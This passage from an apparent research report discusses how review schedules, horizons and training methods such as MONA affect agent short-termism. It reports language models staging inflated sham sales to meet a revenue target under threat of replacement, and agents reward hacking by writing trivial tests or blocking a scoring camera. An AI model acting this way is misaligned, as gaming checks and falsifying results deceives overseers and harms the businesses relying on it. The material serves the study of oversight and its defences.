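An agent that lacks information can also seem short-sighted. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes simulated supply chains in which giving one supplier a better model lowered that supplier's costs but raised the costs of the whole chain. The problem disappeared when the agents shared information. The study calls the agents myopic, but this result concerns a preference for local gains over shared ones, not for early gains over late ones.

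### Are language models impatient?

Psychologists measure people's patience by asking them to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. A common formula values an amount *A* after *D* days at

*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where a higher *k* means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that *k* was below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. At 0.004, it is worth about $71. By this measure the models were considerably more patient than people.

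Sometimes the earlier reward is the better choice, though. In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers studied in detail, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases, though the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

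Other experiments cast doubt on whether most models have stable time preferences. People are usually more willing to wait when the delay is shorter or the extra reward is larger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested did not follow this pattern. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A principal might therefore be able to make an agent give more weight to long-term results by changing its prompt.

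These questionnaire answers are weak evidence about what agents do in long tasks. The rewards are hypothetical, and choosing the larger sum requires no further work, whereas a buyer who wants to restock broccoli has to act on that intention every morning. The answers do make it less likely that the failures in business simulations come from a general dislike of waiting.

### When the prompt announces a consequence

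An announced review can change an agent's behaviour quite sharply if it comes with a target and a threat. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market in which language models run six firms. When the researchers told the agents simply to maximise profit over 90 days, none of the models they evaluated engaged in misconduct. They then ran a 30-day version and told the agents running two rival roasters that the board required $20,000 in revenue: "Hit it, you keep the role. Miss it, you are replaced."

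GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at an inflated price so both could record revenue. When GPT-6 Astra also ran the rival, the firms swapped 30 kilograms at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Payment was due in 90 days, long after the review.

Sugiura and colleagues also tried a profit target of $8,000. A swap could inflate profit too if unsold stock was valued at its purchase price, but revaluing the stock at the end removed most of the gain. The table shows how many runs included an inflated swap when GPT-6 Astra ran the first firm.

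| Model running the rival firm | Revenue target | Profit target, stock not revalued | Profit target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and refused every time, so pressure alone doesn't determine what a model will do. The swaps could also damage real business. After one swap, a firm turned down orders from shops because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee that supported its recorded profit.

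Adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated swaps. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. This is closer to ordinary short-termism, because selling below cost raises revenue now but reduces profits.

This is the clearest evidence that agents react to an announced review, but it is hard to say which part of the announcement mattered. The prompt combined a target with a threat of replacement and said that no other measure would count. An agent could have chased revenue because it was told to, not because it wanted to avoid being replaced. Each run had only one review, so the experiment did not test whether more frequent reviews would have made matters worse.

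### The missing experiment on review frequency

*Cadence* (2026) varied how often one language model inspected another's work on software problems and gave it advice. Frequent inspection helped on 155 problems that the coding agent had failed to solve alone. The agent solved 24 percent of them at an inspection interval of 3 and 14 percent at an interval of 15. The best interval depended on how well the agent was already doing. The inspections carried no score or penalty, so the agent had no reason to choose quick work in preparation for them.

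No published experiment appears to vary how often a language-model agent expects a review that will affect it while keeping the task and the final score the same. Researchers should be able to run one fairly easily with the simulated wholesaler, by telling some agents to expect a review every week and others after 90 days, with replacement as the penalty for poor results in both cases. They could also give some agents weekly reports without a penalty, to separate the effect of information from the effect of the threat. If agents that expected weekly reviews with a penalty bought less stock or protected fewer customers than the rest, the announced schedule would be the likely cause. If all the agents made the same mistakes, better models or training would probably help more than a different schedule.

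## Training with a short horizon on purpose

Some safety researchers want AI agents to have a short horizon because they worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behaviour its designer did not want. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles was harmless and easy to notice. A more capable agent might spend several steps preparing a hack, for instance by interfering with the sensor or test that will later score it. An agent gains nothing from such preparation if training rewards it only for its next action.

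Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if the high score depends on at least two steps that would not have been enough on their own. They expect these hacks to be harder to detect than single-step ones, because early steps can undermine the checks on later steps, and a long plan can lead to situations that no human has seen before. Designers usually correct the reward after they notice a hack, which does not stop the hacks they miss. A short horizon removes the incentive for a multi-step hack whether or not anyone would have caught it.

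*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an early design of this kind, an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If its reward function is wrong about events in the far future, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety. But the agent would also neglect slow projects. A short horizon also doesn't always make an agent cautious. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must survive on a limited budget. Their best strategy can be risk-seeking over a short horizon and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon lengthens, so a short-sighted agent may gamble where its principal would not.

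### Incentives that come back through selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. They were worried about systems that recommend news, which can become more accurate by predicting their users better or by changing them to be more predictable. Changing users improves accuracy only later, so a system that learns from immediate rewards should have no incentive to do it.

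The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. An agent with γ at 0 should therefore defect every time and earn −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would earn 0. Agents that learned by a standard method did defect. But when the researchers added population-based training, which replaces the worst agents with copies of the best, the population often learned to cooperate. An agent that had been cooperating was already receiving the higher rewards when the program ranked it, so the program copied it. Cooperation emerged more often with larger populations and with shorter intervals between rankings.

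Cooperation is harmless in the game. In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training produced accurate recommendations sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

Some agents acted as if they were looking ahead even without any selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so the reward for having cooperated in one round tended to arrive when it was cooperating again, and defecting never looked clearly better.

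Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited the next agent. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game but did not work in the news simulation. A developer who trains agents on immediate rewards but keeps the version with the best long-run results could therefore bring back the incentive the training was meant to remove.

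### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), keeps the one-step horizon and adds foresight to the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *V*(*s*′) is the discounted return it can expect from the next situation, *s*′. A purely short-sighted agent maximises only *r*(*s*, *a*). A MONA agent maximises

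*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *A* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a set of written rules.

In the four-quarter example, the three objectives give these scores for the first quarter's choice, without discounting:

| What training rewards | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|
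| Output this quarter and all later output | 0 + 20 = 20 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Output this quarter only | 0 | 3 |
| Output this quarter and an accurate overseer's approval | 0 + 20 = 20 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

A quarterly metric corresponds to the second row. MONA uses an equally short horizon, but an overseer considers the fourth quarter before the agent receives its score. The overseer's estimate can be rough. The agent chooses the slow project as long as the overseer judges the quick one correctly and values the slow one above 12. If the overseer values the slow project at only 10, the agent will choose the quick one, even if the agent has information showing that the slow one is worth more.

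Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best plan if the approval equals the return that the best agent could expect after the action. If the approval equals the return that a human expert would get afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step.

Approval resembles the interim rewards used in reward shaping, but a designer can't calculate it with the safe formula, γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). With γ at 0, the formula reduces to −Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action and so can't guide the agent's choice. Approval has to change which action looks best. With a longer horizon, this could bring back the bicycle's problem, but a one-step agent will abandon a project only if the overseer scores abandoning it higher than continuing at the time.

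### Why the overseer must not wait for the outcome

The overseer has to guess what an action will lead to, because waiting to find out would remove the short horizon's protection against hacks that take several steps. Suppose the overseer waits until the end of the year and then approves the first quarter's work because the final score was high. If the agent reached that score by a hack, the approval rewards the first step of the hack, and the agent is again learning from distant results.

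Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which they list roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer scores an action | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
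| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it would come from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally and looks at the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the real task | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

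In an experiment on loan decisions, MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced. But hacking returned when a second, unchanging model finished the task and the score for its result served as the approval. The agent had learned to influence the second model's decision.

This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that chatbots gave better advice when customers rated them after seeing a simulated outcome, but the two methods address different problems. Rating after the outcome helps protect against advice that only sounds good, which is a single-step hack. But it also rewards whatever produced the outcome, so Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on foresight and improve the overseer's judgement by other means. Hindsight looks like the better choice for advice on buying a television, where the chatbot can do little to affect whether the product has the right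 features. The choice is much harder for an agent that works for weeks and can influence how its results are measured.

### Tests written by the agent they will judge

In the main experiment with language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, set aside another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

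The test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose the agent writes a varied set of tests that are all correct, and its program passes 60 percent of them. Ignoring the length penalty, it earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If it instead writes ten copies of one trivial test and its program passes them all, it earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training rewards the trivial tests because they raise the program score. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1, so the agent has no reason to make the second step easier.

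Early in training, after 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. Of the ordinary agent's ten tests, nine contained a single word and one was empty, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. That program was eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which reduced its penalties by a further 0.016. The ordinary agent ended with higher training scores, which came from its own tests, but the MONA agent did better on independent tests.

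Both methods used the same rewards, and both agents tried the hack during training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well. The approval was also far from perfect, since it ignored coverage. However, the set-up was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to tell it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The task also had only two steps, so it is weak evidence about whether an overseer can guide an agent through hundreds.

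### A blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks in a four-by-four grid. The agent's intended task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, or after 50 steps. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can hack the task by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, so the hack is always worthwhile for an agent that looks far enough ahead.

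To determine the approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that pushed in only one box could be expected to do from each situation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final results from the data the researchers released for a neural network.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and hacked | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
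| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval, using an agent that calculated its plans exactly. Longer horizons led to more hacking. When they added random errors to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, but even with large errors they could find a somewhat longer horizon at which the agent usually did the task without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval, so bad approval can be worse than none.

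Another run started with a network that always hacked. MONA training replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to train a new network. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking and doesn't just keep it from discovering the hack.

A designer can allow a longer horizon if hacks take longer to set up. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead without hacking. But a designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible has to guess how long they would take.

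Ordinary training doesn't always produce the hack either. In another experiment, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of signalling to each other but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to difficulties with the training and regard the result as inconclusive.

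### What the method costs

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may be hard when the agent is much more capable than the overseer.

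An agent trained with this method is also likely to miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where top players first thought its 37th move was a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored that move badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Missing such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense to give them up where the score is unreliable and a plan the overseer doesn't understand could be either brilliant or a way to exploit the score.

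A one-step training objective doesn't ensure that the agent thinks only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned myopic training in 2020 partly because a model may learn to pursue its own goals while it works. MONA removes one reason training would produce multi-step hacks, but a model could still plan them for some other reason.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls for more experiments to find out whether such methods can be competitive.

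MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, cites the evaluator METR's finding that reward hacking became increasingly evident during 2025. It also reports a hacking rate of 80 percent with the original prompt and still 70 percent with an added request not to reward hack. This weakens the case for relying on instructions, but it doesn't overturn the advice about MONA, because the evaluators could see these hacks. Multi-step hacks that escape detection would be a stronger reason to accept MONA's drawbacks.

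In the grid experiment, the approval came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. In the most useful follow-up so far, Heath replaced that calculation with two simple models that learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little to do either. Longer training could make the agent competent or lead it to hack.

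## Fixed, random and less frequent reviews

A principal can also influence an agent by choosing when to review the agent's work. Inspections cost money, so economists have asked whether a principal should announce the dates, pick them at random, or inspect less often but more thoroughly. Most of their models concern shirking rather than the choice between quick and slow projects, and only some of their conclusions apply to both.

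### Good behaviour on inspection days

An agent who knows the date of an inspection has a reason to work hard just before it and ease off afterwards. American air-quality monitors provide unusually clear evidence of this behaviour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses them to judge whether counties meet its pollution limits, but many of the monitors run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance.

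*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on the days they ran and the days they didn't. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and the gap at other sites disappeared when a monitor was retired. It is hard to think of anything else that follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is very likely the cause. Cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on a monitored day.

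The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution rose by about 9 percent when monitors on a three-day cycle were offline. But it also rose by about 4 percent when daily monitors were offline, and those have no scheduled days off that a polluter could exploit. Local agencies might switch monitors off when they expect bad air, or bad conditions might stop the monitors working, so the published calendar probably explains only part of the 9 percent.

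The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended restricting the monitoring calendar to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and the EPA agreed. This may help less than it seems, because anyone who watches a monitor for a couple of weeks could work out a three-day cycle. Random dates would be harder to predict but also harder to administer.

### When the effects of effort last

A polluter can cut emissions for one day, but much other work has lasting effects. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose product has either high or low quality. Shocks arrive at rate λ and reset the quality, and the new quality is more likely to be high if the firm is making more effort at that moment. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. Nobody outside the firm can see its effort, but the principal can pay for an inspection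 that reveals the current quality to everyone.

Effort improves the firm's reputation only if the better quality lasts until the next inspection. Varas and colleagues show that the firm makes full effort if, at every moment, the expected value of

exp(−(*r* + λ) × time to the next inspection)

is at least *q*, where *r* is the firm's discount rate. The shock rate λ appears alongside *r* because a shock may undo today's work before anyone sees it. The threshold *q* equals *k*(*r* + λ)/λ, where *k* is the cost of a unit of effort.

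Suppose *r* is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 and *k* is 0.45, so that *r* + λ is 1 and *q* is 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The longest interval that keeps the firm working throughout therefore satisfies exp(−interval) = 0.5. This gives 0.69 years, or about 8.3 months, so the principal needs 1.44 inspections a year. If it inspected only once a year, the firm would slack for 3.7 months after each inspection and then work for the remaining 8.3.

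Inspecting on fixed dates wastes some of the principal's money. A month before an inspection, the expression is 0.92, nearly twice what the firm needs to keep working. Random inspections can avoid this surplus if they have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an inspection is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. At a rate of *m* inspections a year, the expression's expected value is always *m*/(*m* + 1), so an average of one inspection a year is enough. Half of the gaps between inspections are then longer than 8.3 months, but the firm can't tell in advance which ones.

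The saving depends on how much incentive the firm needs. The threshold *q* is lower if effort costs the firm less or if the firm cares about quality for its own sake.

| Threshold *q* | Fixed inspections needed per year | Random inspections needed per year | Saving from random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 4.48 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9.49 | 9.00 | 5% |

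Inspecting at random dates saves roughly the same number of inspections in every row, between 0.37 and 0.49 a year. The saving is a large share of all inspections when the principal inspects rarely, but a small share when it inspects about once a month.

### Inspecting to learn

A principal may also need the information from inspections, for instance to steer pupils towards better schools. Random dates provide this information poorly because some inspections come too soon after the last one. Suppose the firm in the example had high quality at its last inspection and, with full effort, would have high quality half the time in the long run. After five weeks, the principal can still be about 96 percent sure that quality is high. After 8.3 months, it can be only 77 percent sure, so an inspection is much more informative. Varas and colleagues prove that fixed dates are best when the principal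 wants only information, and that random inspections with a constant hazard rate are best when it wants only to keep the firm working.

When both matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the principal leaves the firm alone for a set period. At the end of that period, the principal inspects with some probability and otherwise switches to random inspections at a constant rate. In the example, the condition for full effort gives the following costs.

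| Inspection-free period | Chance of an inspection when it ends | Average inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (purely random) | not applicable | 1.00 |
| 0.3 years | 35% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 years | 65% | 1.17 |
| 0.69 years (purely fixed) | 100% | 1.44 |

An inspection-free period of 0.3 years raises the number of inspections by only 5 percent and rules out those that would give the principal the least information. A regulator with many firms could run this policy with two lists, one of recently inspected firms that it leaves alone and one of all other firms, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

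The cost of an inspection also affects the choice. When inspections are cheap and information is valuable, fixed dates are best, because the principal already inspects often enough for information to keep the firm working. When inspections are expensive, random dates are best because they keep the firm working with fewer visits. Varas and colleagues think this fits some real practices. American restaurant inspectors come at random, since a kitchen could clean up for an announced visit. Airlines must check their aircraft after a set number of flight hours, because missing a fault could be disastrous.

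Varas and colleagues limit their result to policies that keep the firm at full effort, and they rule out fines. With a very large fine, even a tiny chance of inspection would be enough to maintain that effort. They expect moderate fines to favour fixed dates, because the timing of inspections would then need to provide less incentive.

The advantage of random dates also depends on how long evidence of shirking lasts. A firm in this model can neglect its product after an inspection and still have high quality at the next one. If each inspection revealed any shirking since the last, as complete records might, an agent could not hide a lapse by working hard later.

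### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Even with perfect records, the best review schedule can depend on the kind of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites the finding that, when the principal can commit to a schedule, random inspections give the best incentives for avoiding a breakdown and fixed inspections give the best incentives for achieving a breakthrough. A bank's risk manager is trying to prevent a breakdown, while an entrepreneur developing a product is working towards a breakthrough.

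The agent's effort changes how long the project is likely to last. Suppose an inspection always catches an agent who has shirked, and the principal then ends the project. The principal can inspect after two months, or secretly toss a coin and inspect after one month or three. The average wait is two months in both cases.

Suppose that in the breakthrough case, an agent who works has a 50 percent chance of finishing the project each month, while a shirking agent's project continues unfinished. In the breakdown case, the project continues if the agent works, but has a 50 percent chance of collapsing each month if the agent shirks.

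| | Inspection after two months | Inspection after one or three months |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough case: chance that a working agent's project is still running when the inspection is due | 25% | 31% |
| Breakthrough case: chance that the inspection catches a shirking agent | 100% | 100% |
| Breakdown case: chance that a working agent's project is still running when the inspection is due | 100% | 100% |
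| Breakdown case: chance that the inspection catches a shirking agent | 25% | 31% |

In the breakthrough case, the principal catches every shirking agent under both schedules, but the fixed date is cheaper because the coin toss makes the principal more likely to pay to inspect an agent who worked. In the breakdown case, the principal always pays to inspect a working agent under both schedules, but the coin toss catches more shirking agents.

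Whether varying the inspection dates helps depends on the agent's attitude to risk over the timing of punishment. In the breakdown case, a shirking agent's project may well have collapsed before a late inspection, so the agent has much more to fear from an early one. The possibility of an inspection after one month therefore adds more threat than is lost when the inspection comes after three. In the breakthrough case, the shirking agent's project will still be there whenever the inspector arrives, so varying the dates has no benefit.

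A coin toss still has a weakness. If the first month passes without an inspection, the agent knows that the next one is two months away and may start to shirk. A constant hazard rate solves this problem because an inspection does not become less likely as time passes.

If effort affects neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, all the chances in the table become 100 percent and the two schedules are equally good. Random dates therefore have no general advantage over fixed ones. They help when an agent can cover up a lapse before the next inspection, or when a lapse may end the project before a late inspection could lead to a penalty.

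### Whether the principal will keep its promise

Random inspections work only if the agent believes the principal will carry them out. Achim and Knoepfle study a regulator who can't commit to a schedule. Firms report whether they are complying with the rules, and the regulator periodically inspects those that say they are. If the policy works, the reports are true, so the regulator knows what every inspection will find before paying for it and is tempted to skip some.

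When inspection dates are fixed, the firm notices at once if the regulator misses one, and the firm stops making an effort. This threat gives the regulator a reason to keep inspecting. When dates are random, the firm can't easily tell whether the regulator is shirking or no inspection was due. If inspections come at random once a year on average, 37 percent of years and 14 percent of two-year periods will have none, even if the regulator keeps its word. Achim and Knoepfle prove that a regulator that can't commit to future inspections gains nothing from randomising, and that predictable inspections are optimal.

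Random inspections would cost the regulator less if it could commit to them. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or inspecting a sample of firms and publishing records that anyone can check. The second idea suits a principal with many agents, because a firm that can't verify its own 10 percent chance of inspection can still see whether the regulator inspected 100 of 1,000 firms.

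### Releasing results in batches

A principal can also collect results continuously but report them less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, more frequent chances for the partners to change their actions, and quicker reports of accumulated information. If the partners observe each other perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they see only noisy results, a lower interest rate makes cooperation easier, but quicker reports can make it harder.

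Suppose two partners see a good or bad result each week. The result is bad 20 percent of the time if both work and 60 percent of the time if one shirks. Shirking saves a partner effort worth 1. Neither can tell whether a bad result came from shirking or bad luck, so their only punishment is to stop cooperating for a while, which hurts them both.

If the partners react to results every week, each must lose 2.5 after a bad one, because shirking raises the chance of a bad result by 40 percentage points and must add an expected loss of 1 (0.4 × 2.5). Even when both work, a fifth of weeks are bad, so each partner loses an average of 0.5 a week to undeserved punishment.

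Now suppose they see the results only at the end of each batch and punish each other only if every week was bad.

| Weeks in a batch | Cost of a punishment to each partner | Chance of punishment per batch if both work | Average loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 4% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 312.5 | 0.16% | 0.125 |

Longer batches reduce the loss because two honest partners rarely have several bad weeks in a row. A single punishment also deters shirking in every week of the batch, but it has to be much more severe. A four-week batch requires a threatened loss of 312.5, so it won't work if future cooperation is worth only 50 to each partner.

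Batching requires hiding the results until the end of the batch from the person doing the work as well as from whoever judges them. In a two-week batch, a partner who learned that the first week was good would know that no punishment could follow and would shirk in the second.

### Rarer and more precise reviews

In the partnership, the quality of the weekly information is fixed. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), the principal chooses how often a signal arrives and how precise it is, and more precise signals cost more. The agent earns a fixed wage, and the principal wants constant effort. The principal's best policy is to look for a rare piece of bad news and dismiss the agent as soon as it arrives. The longer the agent has been employed, the rarer and more precise the bad news becomes.

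The condition for effort helps to explain why. The agent works if

frequency × (*L* − 1) × *W*

is at least the cost of effort. The frequency is how often bad news arrives when the agent works, *L* is how many times more often it arrives when the agent shirks, and *W* is what the agent would lose by being dismissed.

Suppose the cost of effort is 1 and a new employee has a *W* of 1. If bad news is three times as likely when the employee shirks, it must arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year even when they work. An employee who stays has more to lose, so when *W* reaches 2, a rate of 0.25 is enough with the same signal. The rate can be only 0.1 if the principal also pays for a signal with an *L* of 6. The risk of a mistaken dismissal falls so quickly over time that a hard-working agent may keep the job for ever. Wong notes that this fits evidence that job separations become less likely the longer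 people stay.

Rarer bad news does not necessarily save the principal money, and total spending on monitoring eventually rises with the length of employment. The principal accepts this because frequent signals give the agent too much information about their future, which the agent can use to decide when shirking is safe, as the partner did after a good first week.

Wong also finds that more frequent opportunities to monitor don't hurt the principal, who can leave most of them unused. But in the partnership, noisy results arrive every week whether or not anyone wants them. The harm comes from receiving and acting on many weak signals, which a principal can avoid while keeping the option to look at any time.

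### What carries over to slow projects

An agent who prepares for an announced inspection is likely to prefer work that will look good on that date. But choosing the date at random can put a slow project at a greater disadvantage. In the four-quarter example, the agent can safely choose the slow project if the only review comes at the end of the year.

Suppose the reviews instead come at random, once a year on average. The agent may now face one or more reviews before the slow project produces anything. If the agent survives each review with probability *s*, the chance of lasting the year is exp(−(1 − *s*)). The agent prefers the slow project only if this chance exceeds 60 percent, which requires *s* to be above 0.49. With a fixed annual review, any value of *s* is enough. At four reviews a year on average, the threshold is 0.87 for random dates and 0.84 for fixed ones. A principal who knows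 roughly when a slow project should pay off can schedule a fixed review after that date, but can't do this with random reviews.

The mixed policy offers some protection, because the agent knows that no review will come for a while. In the earlier example, however, the firm kept working only if the inspection-free period was at most 8.3 months, and the slow project needs a year. A principal in that position can't rely on reviews of output alone. It could also inspect something that good slow work has from the start, such as careful records or a sound design.

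Many slow projects are attempts at a breakthrough, but the result on breakthroughs supports fixed review dates for them only where the reviewer can distinguish honest work without results from idleness. The result assumes that an agent who has worked but has nothing to show will pass the inspection. In the four-quarter example, the same agent may be dismissed.

Batching needs similar care, because each batch has to be long enough to include the payoff. A run of bad weeks is strong evidence of shirking in the partnership, but the first months of a slow project look the same. Hiding interim results would also deprive an exploring agent of the prompt feedback it needs in Manso's model.

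Wong's policy could make slow projects safer for long-serving agents, who face few dismissals, while leaving newcomers exposed to frequent and unreliable bad news. If slow projects produced that bad news, newcomers would have good reason to choose quick ones. A principal could avoid this by giving newcomers an initial period without the threat of dismissal, but it would then need another way to keep them working.

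Reviewing less often also has a drawback that most of these models leave out. In Gigler and colleagues' model, early reports deter bad investments, and reviewing less often weakens that deterrent.

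## Setting a review schedule for AI agents

A principal who gives an AI agent a long task must decide when to review the work, what to measure and what each result will change. Researchers have tested a few of the available tools on AI agents and a few more on people or companies, but the rest are only proposals.

### A year of software maintenance

Suppose an agent maintains a software product for a year. A badly designed billing module produces 10 support tickets a week. The agent can patch faults as users report them, which closes all 10 tickets every week but leaves the design unchanged. Or it can spend the first 12 weeks rebuilding the module and close only 4 tickets a week in the meantime. The rebuilt module produces 2 tickets a week, and the agent clears the backlog by week 21. Each ticket costs the company $200, plus $20 for every week it stays open.

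| | Patching | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed after 12 weeks | 120 | 48 |
| Cost of tickets after 12 weeks | $24,000 | $33,360 |
| Tickets closed after 52 weeks | 520 | 200 |
| Cost of tickets after 52 weeks | $104,000 | $55,120 |

A longer scoring window doesn't help if the principal counts closed tickets. Patching scores higher than rebuilding after 12 weeks, and its lead is larger after a year, because rebuilding prevents most of the tickets the agent could have closed. If the principal counts costs instead, rebuilding overtakes patching in week 22.

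### Frequent checks for harm and overspending

The principal can't wait 22 weeks to learn that the agent has deleted customer records or is about to spend its annual budget in a weekend. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive constraints and budgets for money, time and computing along with their goals. The principal can check these limits every week and stop the agent or reverse a change if the agent breaches one. These checks don't reward short-term results as long as the weekly figures don't count toward the agent's performance score.

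This separation is a proposal for AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from Ederer and Manso's lemonade stand experiment, in which players saw their profits every period and still explored well if only later profits affected their pay.

The separation can fail in ordinary ways. A tight weekly limit on computing would penalise rebuilding, because rebuilding needs more computing early on. An annual budget with a generous weekly cap is safer. A reviewer who opens the dashboard to check spending will also see 72 open tickets, which may influence which agent they choose for the next job.

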